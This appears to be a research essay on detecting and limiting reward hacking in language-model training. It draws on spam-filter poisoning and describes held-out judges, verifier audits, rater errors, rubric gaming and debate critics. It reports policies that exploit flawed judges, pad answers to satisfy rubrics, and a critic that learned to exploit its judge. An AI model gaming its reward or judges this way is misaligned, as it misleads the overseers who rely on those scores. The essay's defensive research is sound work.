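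They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores look the same as they would if confidence were worth a point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that adding judges doesn't help, because a larger ensemble converges on the shared bias. Steady agreement is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right, especially if all the reward models learned from the same raters, though rising disagreement is still a good reason to collect new labels.

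### A judge the policy never trains against

Spam filters are harder to beat when spammers can't see which messages get through. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an experiment in which only 0.04% of altered spam messages got past a filter when the sender received no feedback. When the sender could see which messages had arrived, 10,000 attempts on one user were enough to find a reliable way through. Blocking remote images in emails cut off this feedback.

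A policy learns from its rewards, so a developer can't hide the training judge's scores from it. But the developer can keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the results. The history of spam filtering suggests that this held-out judge should stay accurate longer, because the policy wasn't optimized against it. An experiment at Scale AI supports this inference.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), one language model provided the training reward by grading a policy's answers to medical and science questions against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect training. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off.

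At each check, the researchers looked at rubric points that the training judge had just started crediting. For medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% at the end. With a more accurate training judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A separate medical benchmark confirmed the problem, as the policy's score under the less accurate judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

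A held-out judge can share the training judge's mistakes, as in Anthropic's check with split preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. A developer who keeps picking the version the held-out judge scores highest will also gradually optimize against that judge, although much more slowly than training would.

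Finding out how often an automatic checker is wrong requires information from outside the training records. Suppose a checker accepts 900 of 1,000 answers. It gives the same rewards whether all 900 are correct or only 500 are, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no analysis of those records can tell the two cases apart.

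They then tested a remedy on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked at only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, the researchers audited accepted answers and used the results to steer the model away from the wrong ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. A few audits could teach the model a lot because this task had one obvious flaw, but a chatbot's mistakes are more varied. Once audits influence training, the developer needs a separate set of audits to check the result.

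### Careless raters and biased raters

A filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from messages designed to corrupt it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of 10,000 training messages could make the popular filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker's messages were very long, so they made up much more than 1% of the text. Checking the labels wouldn't have helped, because these messages were spam and were labeled as spam.

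Nelson and colleagues' best defense trained a small filter with and without each new message, and kept the message out of the main filter's training data if it caused too many new errors on other mail. This caught every message from the general attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed when the attacker wanted to block one particular future email, because the test mail contained nothing similar. Graham-Cumming considered such poisoning real but either impractical or easy to defeat. In his own test, getting about 100 pieces of spam through took 341,700 extra messages.

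A developer could adapt this defense by training a reward model with and without each rater's comparisons, then checking which version better predicts a set of trusted labels. This proposal is an inference from spam filtering. It should catch a hostile or very careless rater, but it would miss any mistake that the trusted labels don't cover.

Random carelessness may do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write Python programs but reversed all the test results for a random share of the problems. When they reversed 20%, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. At 30%, it scored about two points below the model trained on correct results.

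The model could still learn because random errors partly cancel out. If a fraction p of the results are reversed, the average signal falls to (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p of its original strength, which is 60% at an error rate of 20%, 40% at 30%, and zero at 50%.

Systematic errors don't cancel out. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 90.0% with real tests, 87.1% with the larger judge and 70.4% with the smaller one. There was only one run for each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made.

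Having several people rate each answer reduces errors more when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater chooses the worse of two answers 20% of the time. A majority of three will be wrong only 10.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time if all three make the same mistakes.

When raters copy a chatbot's verdicts, they can all make the same mistakes instead of independent ones. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use. Neither report establishes how common such use is. Working conditions may contribute, since AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*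 lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of US data workers.

Many quality checks compare a rater's answers with the majority's. This can identify someone who clicks at random, but it can also penalize the one person who noticed an error. Questions with known answers are a better test, provided they are as hard to judge as the questions raters normally get.

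### Answers that a program can check

Evidence about the sender helped email filters because it was harder to fake than words. The closest equivalent in training is a verifiable reward, based on a known solution, a test of the code or a formal proof. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that such checks are exact in mathematics and code but that nearly every other field relies on a proxy. Even an exact check covers only what it tests. Wen and colleagues' programs passed two easy tests and failed others, and a proof can pass a proof checker without proving the theorem someone meant to prove.

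*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also compares an exact checker with several flawed ones. The policy earned less true reward with a checker that was too lenient in every repeat of the experiment, though the difference wasn't always significant. Flaws that left the ranking of answers unchanged were harmless, and one of the harmless judges was a language model. So a judge can be inexact as long as it consistently scores better answers higher.

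Developers often use rubrics for open-ended work, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that these can fail even with an accurate judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

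The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every false statement it might make. Mentioning a topic or adding a disclaimer also takes little effort, like adding innocent words to spam. By analogy with sender evidence, the most valuable rubric items should be the ones that take work to satisfy, such as a quotation that a program can find in the cited source.

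### Helping raters check

Better-informed raters can make fewer mistakes, and Google DeepMind researchers measured by how much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and reported how confident it was:

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
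|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the 280 cases where it was least sure | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Human raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 cases where its confidence was low. On those cases, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining the two therefore worked better than using either alone.

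Raters' accuracy also depended on what they were shown. On the uncertain cases, search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong.

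In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, unaided individuals reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. Evidence from the AI no longer helped, and seeing its full output and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether assistance still works. These raters judged single sentences about facts they could look up, which is much easier than judging a long report.

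An AI critic can also help a judge that is weaker than the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. In some runs, the stronger model also acted as a critic, arguing against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. More importantly, accuracy fell after the peak without the critic but held up with it.

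Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit the critic learned to exploit the judge too. The judge was also a language model, so people might respond differently. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, the raters became no more accurate. Neither study tested giving the judge more time, which might have helped the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' study.

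### A worked example: when to stop and retrain

Suppose a company's raters approve 90% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve 540 correct ones and 80 wrong ones, so 12.9% of the approved answers are wrong. Before training, the company measures this rate by having experts check a large sample of answers.

After each round of training, experts with full access to sources and no time limit check 400 randomly chosen approved answers. If nothing has changed, they should find about 52 wrong ones, and they will find 64 or more by chance in about one round out of 25. The company therefore decides to stop training whenever they find at least 64.

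After one round, approval rises from 62% to 73.2%. That could happen in several ways:

| What changed | Correct answers | Share of wrong answers that raters approve | Wrong answers expected in 400 checks | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model became more accurate | 76% | 20% | 26 | Continue |
| It became more accurate and more convincing | 68% | 37.5% | 66 | Borderline |
| It only became more convincing | 60% | 48% | 105 | Stop and retrain |

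The approval rate is the same in all three cases, but the expert check clearly separates the first from the last. In the middle case, it stops training only about 60% of the time. At 15 minutes per answer, 400 checks take 100 hours. Measuring disagreement among reward models takes much less time, so the company could measure it continuously and run the expert check earlier if disagreement rises.

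If the check stops training, the company should retrain the reward model on labels from the experts, or from raters who have seen the experts' evidence, and then check the next policy on new answers. More comparisons from the same raters aren't enough, because those raters have already approved the wrong answers. This procedure works only if the experts can find out which answers are right. If they can't, the company has no reliable count of wrong answers to compare with the limit of 64.
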